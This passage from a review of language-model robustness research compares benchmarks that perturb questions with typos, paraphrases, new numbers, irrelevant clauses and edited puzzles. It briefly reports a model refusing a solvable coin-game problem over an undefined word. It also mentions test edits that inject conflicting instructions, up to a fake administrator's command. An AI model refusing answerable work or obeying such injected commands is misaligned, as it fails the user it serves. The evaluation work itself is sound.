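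On HumanEval, word-level edits cut scores to nearly zero. Qwen3 32B fell from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models had copied the broken words into their code, and a line like "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)" won't run even if the underlying idea is right. On GSM8K, padding lowered Qwen3 32B's score from 65% to 20%, while augmentation raised Llama 3.3 70B's from 54% to 66%. Brittlebench interprets Qwen's fall as unstable reasoning. But padding doesn't change the problem, and the score would also fall if the model gave its answer in a form the scoring software didn't recognise.

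Brittleness was about one half for most of the open models and somewhat over a quarter for the commercial ones. It was above one half on MMLU and GPQA and lower on the other four benchmarks. The team thinks this is because many models score similarly on MMLU and GPQA and now differ mainly in robustness to wording. For small models on GPQA, guessing seems a likelier explanation, since a guess can easily change with the wording.

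A single edit changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases, counting even swaps between models with nearly equal scores. The average rank correlation, which is 1 when the order stays the same, was 0.82 for typos and 0.63 for added line breaks. One swap between neighbours gives a correlation of 0.94, so typos had about the same effect as three such swaps.

### How much is due to scoring

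Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers score answers. They wrote 12 versions of the instructions that accompany a question, for instance with numbers instead of letters for the options, and left the question itself unchanged. They tested seven models, including Gemma 2, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and scored the answers in two ways.

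A common way to score multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities a model assigns to the options, without generating a reply, and count the most probable option as its answer. This can go wrong if a new instruction makes the model likely to open with a phrase such as "The answer is", because the options then have tiny probabilities that may not reflect which one it would have chosen. The alternative is to have the model write a reply and use another model to judge whether it matches the correct answer.

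When Gemma 2 was scored by probabilities on ARC-Challenge, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (Hua and colleagues also report a range of 17 points for the judge, which is impossible for twelve scores with such a small standard deviation. A range of 1.7 would fit.) Using the judge also raised the average rank correlation between instructions for the four open models from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark, the correlation was 0.96 by either method, because the standard scoring software already checks whether two expressions are equal.

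HELM contains a similar case from 2022. Meta's open model OPT scored 79.1% on the common-sense test HellaSwag when each possible answer came in a separate prompt. It scored 30.2%, close to guessing, when one prompt listed all the answers.

Better scoring doesn't remove all of the sensitivity. On GPQA, the rank correlation for the four open models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, with 12 answers per question. All 12 got the same grade on 73% of the questions. The researchers take this as a sign of stability, but on the other 27% of questions (48% on GPQA), whether the answer was right depended on the instruction. They always took the model's most probable words, so chance is unlikely to explain much of this. Average accuracy hardly changes because the differences largely cancel out.

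*Brittlebench* avoids the worst of these problems because it scores the model's written answer. But its software accepts an answer only between a particular pair of tags, so a correct letter without the tags scores zero. On the unedited questions, GPT-5 gets 74.0%, less than the 75.7% of Qwen3 4B, a much smaller model. Minimal reasoning may explain this, but missing tags might also contribute.

A second experiment with Claude Opus 4.5 suggests how much the scoring could matter. It compared the model's results with and without step-by-step reasoning, using the three most damaging word-level edits, and this time excluded any question where the software failed to find an answer. Without reasoning, Claude scored 92.0% on the original questions and 89.2% on the edited ones, a drop of 2.8 points. In the main results, it scored 78.6% on the originals and lost an average of 5.1 points to the same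 three edits. Unreadable answers may explain part of this difference. Averaging probably explains another part, because the second experiment seems to pool all the questions, which gives more weight to large benchmarks such as MMLU. Reasoning reduced the drop only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

### Rankings of 34 models under paraphrase

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) found that model rankings were fairly stable, which seems to contradict the 63% figure. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions and tested 34 models on them. On all six benchmarks, the rankings on the original questions closely matched those on the paraphrases, with a Kendall's tau above 0.9.

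Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of models that keep their order minus the share that swap. Thirty-four models form 561 pairs, so a tau of 0.9 means about 28 pairs swapped. *Brittlebench* counts a ranking as changed if even one pair swaps, so by that standard these rankings would almost certainly have changed too.

The 34 models' average accuracies also range widely, from 24% to 87%, so a change of a few points won't move a model far in the ranking. The two results suggest that rewording seldom makes a weak model look better than a strong one but can easily reorder models with similar scores, and people who consult a ranking are often choosing between such models.

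Lunardi and colleagues found that paraphrasing lowered accuracy for most models. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did worse on the paraphrases, five did about the same and one did better. Average accuracy was about 59% on the original questions and 54% on the paraphrases, which suggests a drop of roughly five points, although the two averages may not cover exactly the same questions.

Between 15% and 30% of questions got more than one answer across the six versions. The most consistent small models were often the least accurate, which puzzled the researchers. The reason may be that some weak models chose the same option every time, which would make them perfectly consistent even if they had learned nothing about the questions. In the table of scores, four of the weakest models have identical accuracies on every benchmark, as they would if they all kept choosing the same option.

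The experiment's main weakness is that nobody read the paraphrases to check them. Lunardi and colleagues cite the steady rise in the number of different answers as they added paraphrases as evidence that the meaning survived. But adding a version can never reduce the number of different answers a model has given, so the number would also have risen if the paraphrases had been wrong. They also scored the models by the most probable first token, the kind of method that Hua and colleagues criticise. This is less of a problem here because the instruction stayed the same throughout.

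### Synonyms and sentence structure in 23 models

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested changes of vocabulary and changes of grammar separately. Llama 3.3 70B wrote two versions of each question. In one, it replaced words with synonyms. In the other, it kept the words but changed the sentence structure, for example from active to passive, after a grammar parser had found which changes were possible. The researchers then tested 23 models on MMLU, the reading test SQuAD, and AMEGA, which asks for written answers about medical cases.

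| Benchmark | Average drop from synonyms | Average drop from new structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy) | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA (score out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Replacing words with synonyms significantly lowered the MMLU scores of 22 of the 23 models. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface word patterns than on an abstract grasp of grammar.

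Some of the synonyms, however, changed more than the wording. One MMLU question asks which approach expresses the idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct answer is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of a famous theory by the psychologist Abraham Maslow. In the edited version it became "Ladder of necessities", and another option, "Expectancy-value", became "Anticipation-benefit", even though Llama had been told to keep technical terms. A student who had learned the theory by name might well hesitate over the new options, and the researchers report no human check of how often such changes occurred.

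Damaged terminology would also explain why larger models lost more on MMLU, where the correlation between a model's size and its drop was 0.84. A small model that is mostly guessing has little to lose when a technical term disappears, but a large model that needed the term to answer correctly may then get the question wrong. The smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, scored 13.3% on the original questions and didn't drop at all, while GPT-OSS 120B scored 86.1% and lost 9.7 points. On SQuAD, where the answer is in the passage and the edits had to leave it intact, larger models tended to lose less. Kostić and colleagues take these results to mean that the effect of size depends on the task, but the quality of the edits may matter just as much.

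Both this experiment and *Brittlebench* tested Llama 3.3 70B. The model lost 9.3 points on MMLU when Kostić and colleagues swapped in synonyms, but only 0.8 points on average over six benchmarks in *Brittlebench*, where GPT-4o paraphrased the questions with different words. The benchmarks aren't the same, but a tenfold difference for one model suggests that how researchers carry out an edit matters at least as much as what they call it.

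The MMLU rankings barely changed, with a tau of 0.98 for synonyms, so two or three of the 253 pairs of models swapped places. The rankings on SQuAD and AMEGA were less stable, with tau between 0.87 and 0.93. Based on these results, Kostić and colleagues call leaderboards brittle, whereas Lunardi and colleagues call rankings with similar values relatively stable.

### Typos in increasing amounts

The experiments above mostly apply each edit at a single strength, and it's hard to know which strength resembles real typing. In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) put typos into 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in each question. They tested twelve open models with up to 14 billion parameters, so their results don't extend to large commercial models.

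On MMLU, accuracy fell steadily as the share of misspelled words rose. Phi-3.5-mini lost the most, up to 10.6%. Brittlebench found a similar decline in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B as the number of typos increased. A drop measured with typos in half of the words is therefore likely to overstate the harm from occasional typos.

Kodavali and Singh also repeated the random placement of edits three times. On MMLU, the scores had a standard deviation of about half a point to one point, depending on the test. A difference of that size between two models may therefore reflect only which words got typos.

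They found no clear trend on GPQA, and suggest that the difficulty of the questions outweighs the effect of typos. This is consistent with GPQA's high brittleness in the other benchmark, because a model that is guessing can change many answers while its accuracy stays level.

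## GSM-Symbolic: the same arithmetic problem with new names, numbers and irrelevant facts

Typos and paraphrases don't change a problem's numbers, so a model that memorised the question during training may recognise the edited version and repeat the answer. This is a particular worry with GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 school arithmetic problems that has been public since 2021. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates and generated 50 new versions of each, for a total of 5,000 questions. It then tested 25 models.

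### From a problem to a template

In one of the original problems, Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys, and the task is to find how many balls came in the tube. The answer is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14.

The template replaces Sophie with a random name and the nephew with a nephew, cousin or brother. Each number becomes a variable with a permitted range:

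| Variable | Original value | Range in the template |
|---|---|---|
| Building blocks (*x*) | 31 | 5 to 100 |
| Stuffed animals (*y*) | 8 | 5 to 100 |
| Stacking rings (*z*) | 9 | 5 to 100 |
| Bouncy balls (*ans*) | 14 | 85 to 200 |
| All toys (*total*) | 62 | 100 to 500 |

The values must also satisfy *x* + *y* + *z* + *ans* = *total*. For example, 20 blocks, 35 animals, 12 rings and 90 balls make 157 toys. The new question gives every number except the 90, and the model has to work out 157 − (20 + 35 + 12) = 90. Other templates have different conditions, often requiring a division to give a whole number.

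Mirzadeh and colleagues read ten versions of each template. After testing the models, they also reread any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

### What each kind of change can show

The templates let the researchers change the names, the numbers or the conditions separately:

| Change | Correct answer | Possible reason for a new error |
|---|---|---|
| New names | same as before | the model relies on the exact wording |
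| New numbers | new, by the same method | the model memorised the old answer, or slips on the new arithmetic |
| Added condition | new, with more steps | the problem is harder |
| Irrelevant clause | same as before | the model uses a number without checking whether it matters |

Changing only the names tests invariance, but it is a weak test of memorisation, because a model that has stored "14" as the answer to the toy problem can still give 14 when Sophie becomes Maria. Changing the numbers makes the stored answer wrong. A model that has memorised the method can still pass, though, so a good score doesn't show whether it could solve an unfamiliar kind of problem.

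One question asks how much a 60-minute phone call costs, and its harder versions add conditions to the pricing. In the simplest version, every minute costs $0.60, so the call costs $36. In the standard version, the price drops to $0.50 a minute after 10 minutes, which lowers the total to $31. A harder version adds a further drop to $0.30 after 25 minutes, for a total of $24, and the hardest also takes 25% off bills over $10, for a total of $18. Each added condition makes the problem harder for anyone, so a lower score isn't by itself a sign of poor reasoning.

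The last kind of change adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis still count, so the answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five and answered 185. Jia and Liang similarly added distracting sentences to reading passages.

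### The original results

All the models in these tests are now obsolete. Each saw eight worked examples before every question. These are the accuracies, in percent, for six of them:

| Model | Original 100 | New names | New numbers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 88.6 | 83.1 | 79.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 75.6 | 75.5 | 74.6 |
| Phi-3 medium | 89.0 | 91.8 | 89.0 | 82.5 |
| Phi-3 small | 89.0 | 88.4 | 83.7 | 83.7 |
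| Phi-3.5 mini | 88.0 | 89.1 | 84.9 | 82.1 |
| Mathstral 7B | 80.0 | 81.0 | 77.3 | 74.0 |

On average, changing only the names raised accuracy by about one percentage point, changing only the numbers lowered it by about two, and changing both lowered it by about five. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, scored 95.0% on the originals and 94.9% on the new versions.

Extra clauses did much more damage:

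| Model | New names and numbers | One more condition | Two more conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The paper's best-known figure, a drop of up to 65%, comes from Phi-3 mini, whose score fell 65.7 percentage points from 83.7% on the full GSM8K test. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models try to replicate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

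GSM-Symbolic also repeated the irrelevant-clause test with eight worked versions of the same question in the prompt, none containing the clause. This barely helped Phi-3 medium or Llama 3 8B, but accuracy rose from 4.7% to 48.3% for a small Gemma model and from 16.2% to 62.5% for Mistral 7B. These weaker models may have copied the method from the examples and ignored the new clause. Doing so gives the right answer here, so a correct answer on this test doesn't prove that the model judged the clause irrelevant.

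### Sampling variation

Mirzadeh and colleagues found it noteworthy that a model's score varied between the 50 sets of 100 questions. For Gemma 2 9B, the gap between the best and worst scores was more than 12 points. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) replied that chance alone would produce this much variation. If a model gets each question right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its percentage score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 10√(*p*(1 − *p*)). For Gemma's average of 79.1%, that is about 4 points, while the observed standard deviation was 3.0.

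The score on the original questions is just as uncertain. Phi-3.5 mini got 88 of them right, and a 95% interval for that score runs from about 80% to 93%, which includes its 82.1% average on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported significant differences for most models, but they treated the original score as exact. When Ivanova and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in both scores, they found no significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. Of the other four, three did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better.

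Two of those four significant differences, for Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, are doubtful because a copying error may explain them. In the published table, the base and instruction-tuned versions of several models, including these two, have identical results on the new questions, down to the standard deviation, although some of these pairs differ widely on the original questions.

Mirzadeh and colleagues responded in a revised preprint, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They concede that the differences are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a question should be able to answer it whatever the names are, so the score should hardly vary when only the names change. But Gemma 2 9B failed some renamed versions of questions that it had answered correctly.

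Most of the models ran without random sampling, so the new names probably caused the errors that made their answers inconsistent. But average accuracy didn't fall when only the names changed, so these errors don't support the separate claim that models score lower on new versions because they memorised the originals.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open models again and used a method that compares each original with its own new versions. They fitted this equation to each model's answers:

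log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bV* + *u*ₜ

Here *p* is the chance of a correct answer, *V* is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and *u*ₜ adjusts for the difficulty of template *t*. If *b* is clearly different from zero, changing the names and numbers affected the chance of a correct answer. Because the 50 versions of a template resemble each other, the researchers estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole templates.

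The difference was significant for 8 of the 20 models. Chance alone would produce a significant result in about one in 20 such tests, so the effect seems real for some models but is far from universal. The other 12 models may also have had a drop too small to detect with 100 templates. In the original table, 22 of the 25 models score lower on the new versions. But all of them answered the same questions, so they could all have done worse because the new questions were harder.

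### Larger numbers

The toy template can't produce the original problem, because its ranges exclude the 62 toys and the 14 balls. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, the version of their critique published in ICLR Blogposts, Ivanova and colleagues propose smaller ranges, such as 4 to 40 balls. They tested two models on plain sums and used the results to estimate how often each would get all three calculations in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5 mini, the estimate was 86.6% with the smaller numbers and 82.1% with the template's numbers, a gap of 4.5 points, which is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9. For Llama 3 8B, the gap was only 0.8 points.

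These estimates cover a single template, and a model may calculate differently within a worked solution. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations in Gemma 2 9B's solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. If a problem takes four calculations, this difference would explain about two points of Gemma's eight-point drop.

Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the numbers are larger throughout the benchmark, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had described the increase as insignificant. The share of numbers below a given size differs between the two sets by up to 12 percentage points. To account for the larger numbers, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in each question, which gives about 5.1 for the original toy problem and 6.1 for the version with 157 toys. When they included this measure in the equation,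 the difference between originals and new versions was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

Długosz and colleagues also changed the worked examples in the prompt, for instance by having the model write a short program so that a computer would do the arithmetic. For Phi-2, the difference disappeared with the programs, which suggests that weak arithmetic caused it. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, the difference disappeared when the researchers reworded the examples, and the size of the numbers did not fully explain it. They attribute the difference in these two models to patterns learned in training, though they can't rule out extreme sensitivity to the prompt's format. There is therefore some evidence of memorisation in a few small models, which is much less than the original paper suggested about language models in general.

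### Whether the irrelevant clauses were irrelevant

The drops from irrelevant clauses are too large for sampling error or bigger numbers to explain. However, a clause meant to be irrelevant can accidentally change the correct answer, and Apple never released this part of the benchmark. Some of the published examples are clearly valid. In one, a shopper buys supplies at prices that apply "now", and the question mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90.

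*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus wrote a new clause for each of 1,000 questions, 945 of which were usable. The models' accuracy dropped about as much as in the original paper. GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of the clauses as irrelevant. One of these says that four of the boys in a problem are siblings of some of the girls. A rejected clause says that three of a basketball player's shots were worth two points instead of three, which plausibly changes the total.

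On the approved questions, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was significant. The test used the same release of GPT-4o that lost 32 points in 2024, so progress in newer models can't explain why GPT-4o did better this time. The choice of clauses must matter a great deal.

The result doesn't show that Apple's clauses were equally bad, since Opus wrote the new ones. The filter may also have favoured obviously irrelevant clauses, which are easier to ignore. When Opus did the judging instead, it approved 36% of the clauses rather than 12%, so which clauses pass depends on the judge, but the drop was still not significant. A sample of 117 questions is too small to reliably detect a drop of a few points, though it is large enough to detect one of 30 points.

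### New names and number formats in 677 pairs

A study from April 2026 found much greater sensitivity to small edits. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, made 677 pairs of GSM8K problems, each an original and a meaning-preserving variant. In 341 pairs they changed the characters' names, and in 336 they changed the format of numbers, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They tested three open models and counted flips, as a share of all pairs:

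| Model | New names | New number format | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% |

These flip rates are hard to reconcile with the earlier results. A flip requires a correct answer to the original, so Mistral must have solved at least 63% of the original problems in the number-format pairs. Mirzadeh and colleagues measured 40% and 56% on GSM8K for the Mistral releases just before and after this one. They also found that Llama 3 8B got 74% of the original questions right and did slightly better with new names. If new names had flipped 23.5% of its answers in that test, they would also have had to correct nearly all of its wrong answers. Different prompts, scoring rules and selections of problems may explain part of the conflict, but the flip rates need confirmation before they count as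 strong evidence of fragile reasoning.

Han and colleagues also looked inside the models for the cause of the flips. For 60 flipped problems per model, they replaced part of the model's internal state, one layer at a time, with its state on the original problem. This restored the right answer in 43 of the 60 cases for Llama, three for Mistral and none for Qwen. The fault in Llama therefore often seems to lie in a part of the network that researchers can locate, but the team's attempts at repair corrected only about 12% of Llama's flips.

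### Seven families of edits at five levels

In August 2026, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* edited the 100 original problems behind GSM-Symbolic in seven ways. A language model generated 5,673 candidate questions, of which 4,473 passed automatic checks. Six of the seven types of edit should leave the answer the same, and the seventh makes the question unanswerable.

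Most families have five severity levels. For five of these families, the software sets the level by measuring how much of the text changed. The measure is 1 − 2*M*/*T*, where *M* is the number of matching characters and *T* is the combined length of the two texts. Each family has its own cut-offs, so level 3 for typos is not comparable to level 3 for paraphrases.

The collapse point is the lowest level at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its own accuracy on the unedited problems. The strongest model, o4-mini, scored 98.0% on those, so it collapses when it falls below 78.4%. The threshold for phi4-mini, which started at 72.3%, is 57.8%. These are the collapse points:

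| Edit | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | none | none | none | none |
| Misspellings and other noise | none | none | none | 2 |
| Formatting | none | none | none | none |
| Irrelevant sentences | none | none | 1 | none |
| Padding with extra detail | none | none | 3 | none |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Unanswerable question | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

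Using each model's own baseline keeps a weak model from failing just because it started low. But a result of "none" can hide a considerable loss, since o4-mini could drop 19 points without counting as collapsed. The study therefore also reports stability, which is accuracy with more weight on heavily edited questions. For paraphrase, noise and formatting, stability was at least 0.96 for o4-mini and 0.91 for Gemini, close to their baselines. Both models also scored about 0.95 or higher when irrelevant sentences were added, which fits the small drops that *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* found with approved clauses.

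The test set-up can also change a model's score by more than many of the edits do. GPT-4o mini got 89% of the unedited problems right here but 95% of the same problems in the original GSM-Symbolic tests, which gave it eight worked examples.

Every model's performance dropped sharply under conflicting instructions, which range from a mild suggestion to a fake administrator's command. Some of these failures may not be errors, because a model that obeys an added instruction may be doing what the prompt asks.

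For unanswerable questions, the five levels are different kinds of problem rather than degrees of severity. GPT-4o mini graded each reply from 0 to 1 according to how clearly it recognised that the question had no answer:

| Why the question has no answer | Average scores of the four models |
|---|---|
| Missing information | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Fabricated evidence | 0.78 to 0.90 |
| A value nobody can know yet | 0.36 to 0.74 |
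| A made-up person or thing | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| An impossible premise | 0.07 to 0.08 for three models, 0.47 for phi4-mini |

The models usually did the arithmetic and gave a number even when the premise was impossible, as it would be if someone ate 12 of their 8 apples. Surprisingly, the weakest model, phi4-mini, did best, and nobody has checked the grades against human judgements. The prompt asked for a final numerical answer, which may have discouraged objections. But the same models nearly always noticed missing information, so the prompt is probably not the whole explanation. A model can still do the calculation when the premise is impossible, but not when a number is missing.

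## RoR-Bench: small edits that change the right answer

RoR-Bench changes a word or phrase in a well-known puzzle so that the familiar solution gives the wrong answer. This makes it closely resemble CheckList's directional tests. It differs from GSM-Symbolic, which changes a problem's names and numbers but keeps the method for solving it the same.

### From contrast sets to familiar puzzles

The idea goes back to the hand-edited contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues, who defined them with a distance d(x, x′) between an original input x and an edited input x′. If y′ is the correct answer to x′, the neighbourhood of x is the set {(x′, y′) | d(x, x′) < ε}, and a contrast set is any sample from it. The definition limits only how much the input changes, so two almost identical items can need different answers.

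Classic puzzles appear many times on the web with their solutions, so a test of this kind for current models can start from them. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) built RoR-Bench this way at ByteDance and described it in *Recitation over Reasoning*.

One RoR-Bench problem describes a boat that can sail at 15 km/h in still water, on a river that flows at 3 km/h. The boat goes downstream from A to B in 8 hours, and the question is how long the return trip takes. The modified problem changes one word, so that the boat *drifts* from A to B.

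| | Original: the boat travels | Modified: the boat drifts |
|---|---|---|
| Speed from A to B | 15 + 3 = 18 km/h | 3 km/h |
| Distance | 18 × 8 = 144 km | 3 × 8 = 24 km |
| Speed from B to A | 15 − 3 = 12 km/h | 15 − 3 = 12 km/h |
| Right answer | 12 hours | 2 hours |
| Answer from OpenAI's o1 | 12 hours | 12 hours |

On the modified problem, o1 added the boat's own speed to the current as if the engine were running. It made the same mistake when the problem called the boat "floating", but accounted for the change when the problem used both words together.

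### Design and results

Seventeen annotators collected simple puzzles, mostly brain teasers and children's exercises, from the web and modified them. Each new problem had to require a completely different solution, have only one reasonable answer, and look as similar to the original as possible. At least one of six moderators then checked each pair. The benchmark is in Chinese and has 158 pairs of text problems, about half of them mathematical, and 57 pairs with images.

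Each model tried every text problem five times, and GPT-4o compared the answers with a reference answer. The table shows some of the scores, in percent. The two columns on the right come from a second run, in which the models were also told that the problem was correct as written.

| Model | Original | Modified | Original, with guarantee | Modified, with guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 86.1 | 26.3 |
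| o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 86.2 | 41.0 |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.0 | 24.9 | 87.1 | 31.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9 | 20.9 | 44.4 | 31.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9 | 26.6 | 79.0 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 26.8 | 72.4 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.3 | 13.2 | 36.2 | 13.5 |
| Average of all 25 entries | 72.9 | 20.9 | 69.7 | 26.0 |

Yan and colleagues report an average loss of more than 50 percentage points, and often more than 60 for the best models. The average loss is about 71% of the original score.

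Models that scored higher on the original problems also tended to score higher on the modified ones, with a correlation of about 0.72. But a straight line fitted to the 25 pairs of scores rises by only about 2.4 points on the modified problems for every 10 points on the originals, so the stronger models in this group generally had larger gaps between the two scores. Long reasoning before the answer didn't help much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 26.8% on the modified problems without it and 25.1% with it.

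Many of o1's failures can't be due to chance, because it got 57% of the modified problems wrong on all five attempts. Unsolvable problems account for only a small part of its low score. Thirty-two of the modified text problems are unsolvable, and o1 recognised this just 14% of the time, but leaving them out would raise its overall score on modified problems only from 30% to about 34%.

The choice of puzzles probably widens the gap somewhat. The annotators looked for originals that leading models could already solve, so scores on almost any replacement would tend to be lower. RoR-Bench doesn't include equally simple puzzles that don't resemble famous ones, which would show how much lower. Still, it's hard to believe that this effect accounts for a 52-point gap on problems meant to be at primary-school level.

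### Whether the odd condition looks like a misprint

Another RoR-Bench problem has two cars leave cities 300 km apart, at 60 and 70 km/h, and asks when they will meet. The original has them driving towards each other, but the modified version has them driving away from each other, so they never meet. A person who got the modified question from a friend might well assume that the friend had mixed up the directions, and answer the intended question. A model that does the same is arguably being helpful.

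To test this, Yan and colleagues told the models that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and to follow the wording literally. The average score on modified problems rose by only about 5 points, though o1 and GPT-4.5 each gained about 11. If the guarantee stopped the models from treating the edits as misprints, then that mistake explains roughly a tenth of the average gap and a fifth of the gap for those two models.

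The guarantee also made some models too literal. Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems fell by 37 points. In one problem about whether a coin game was fair, the model refused to answer because the problem did not define "fair".

Worked examples helped a little more. For nine of the models, showing the original problem and its solution raised the score on modified problems by about 5 points on average, or 13 with the guarantee added. Showing five other modified problems with their answers, which should have warned the models to expect tricks, raised it by 10 points.

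Some of the reference answers are open to question. In one classic puzzle, four people need 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes to cross a river and share a swimming ring that carries two. The usual plan is to carry the ring back and forth, which takes 17 minutes. In the modified version, the three fastest can swim without the ring, so in the reference answer the two slowest share it while the others swim, which takes 10 minutes. Yan and colleagues say that o1 fell into the old pattern of carrying the ring back. But the time limit in the modified question is still 17 minutes, and the old plan meets it. The GPT-4o judge was told not to question the reference answer, so it would probably mark a valid plan as wrong. One example can't show how common this is, but it means that recitation doesn't fully explain the low scores.

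Yan and colleagues give no human scores. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, supply some for a similar test with 30 pairs of riddles. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the edited version he rides out on Monday, and there is no trick left to find. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered without extended reasoning, as did 100 people, each of whom got six of the items:

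| | Genuine riddles | Edited riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

So the edited riddles are clearly answerable, and most people read them literally even though many end with "How is this possible?", which hints at a trick. But this doesn't fully answer the misprint objection, because Fascendini and colleagues excluded responses from people who reported knowing the riddle, and someone who has never heard the original has no reason to suspect a misprint. A fairer comparison would use people as familiar with the original riddles as the models are.

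The researchers tested memorisation more directly by giving each model the first 40% of every genuine riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the edited version. This would be expected if familiarity with the original causes the errors, whether the model repeats the old answer automatically or interprets the edited riddle as a mistaken version of the original.

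### MATH-Perturb: keeping or breaking the method

RoR-Bench has no edits that change the answer but keep the method, so it can't show whether models struggle with any new version of a puzzle or only with those that need a new method. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers both cases, using 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of American school competition problems. Twelve doctoral students wrote a simple and a hard version of each problem. The original method still works on the simple version but fails on the hard one. Both versions change the answer, so a model that repeats the original answer gets both wrong.

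| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

Simple edits lowered scores only a little, as new numbers did in GSM-Symbolic. The hard edits lowered every score substantially, but the annotators were told to make these problems require more advanced skills. For instance, they raised the degree of a polynomial or made the numbers too large for trial and error. A student who had never seen the original would also find the new problem harder, so memorised methods can't explain the whole drop.

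To separate the two causes, Huang and colleagues read 20 errors each from o1-mini and Claude, all on hard edits of problems that the model had solved in an easier version. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to memorisation. In one case, the original problem was to find the chance that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table sit in consecutive seats. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard edit, the three give talks in a set order, and the first speaker must sit next to the second, and the second next to the third. The second speaker must therefore sit in the middle, so only 10 × 2 = 20 of the 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible orders are suitable, and the chance is 1/36. Claude treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

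o1-mini got 21.5% of the hard edits wrong, so if the 40% is right, memorisation made o1-mini fail at most about nine problems in a hundred. This estimate is rough because it rests on 20 errors per model. It is still far smaller than the gap on RoR-Bench, perhaps because competition problems are less famous than children's puzzles and their edits look less like mistakes.

Giving models the original problem with its solution helped nearly all of them on the simple edits. On the hard edits, it corrected many wrong answers but also made many correct answers wrong, and most models gained less than five points. The solution contains useful mathematics, but it can also lead a model to copy a method that no longer works.

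### ConditionedMath: when reasoning makes things worse

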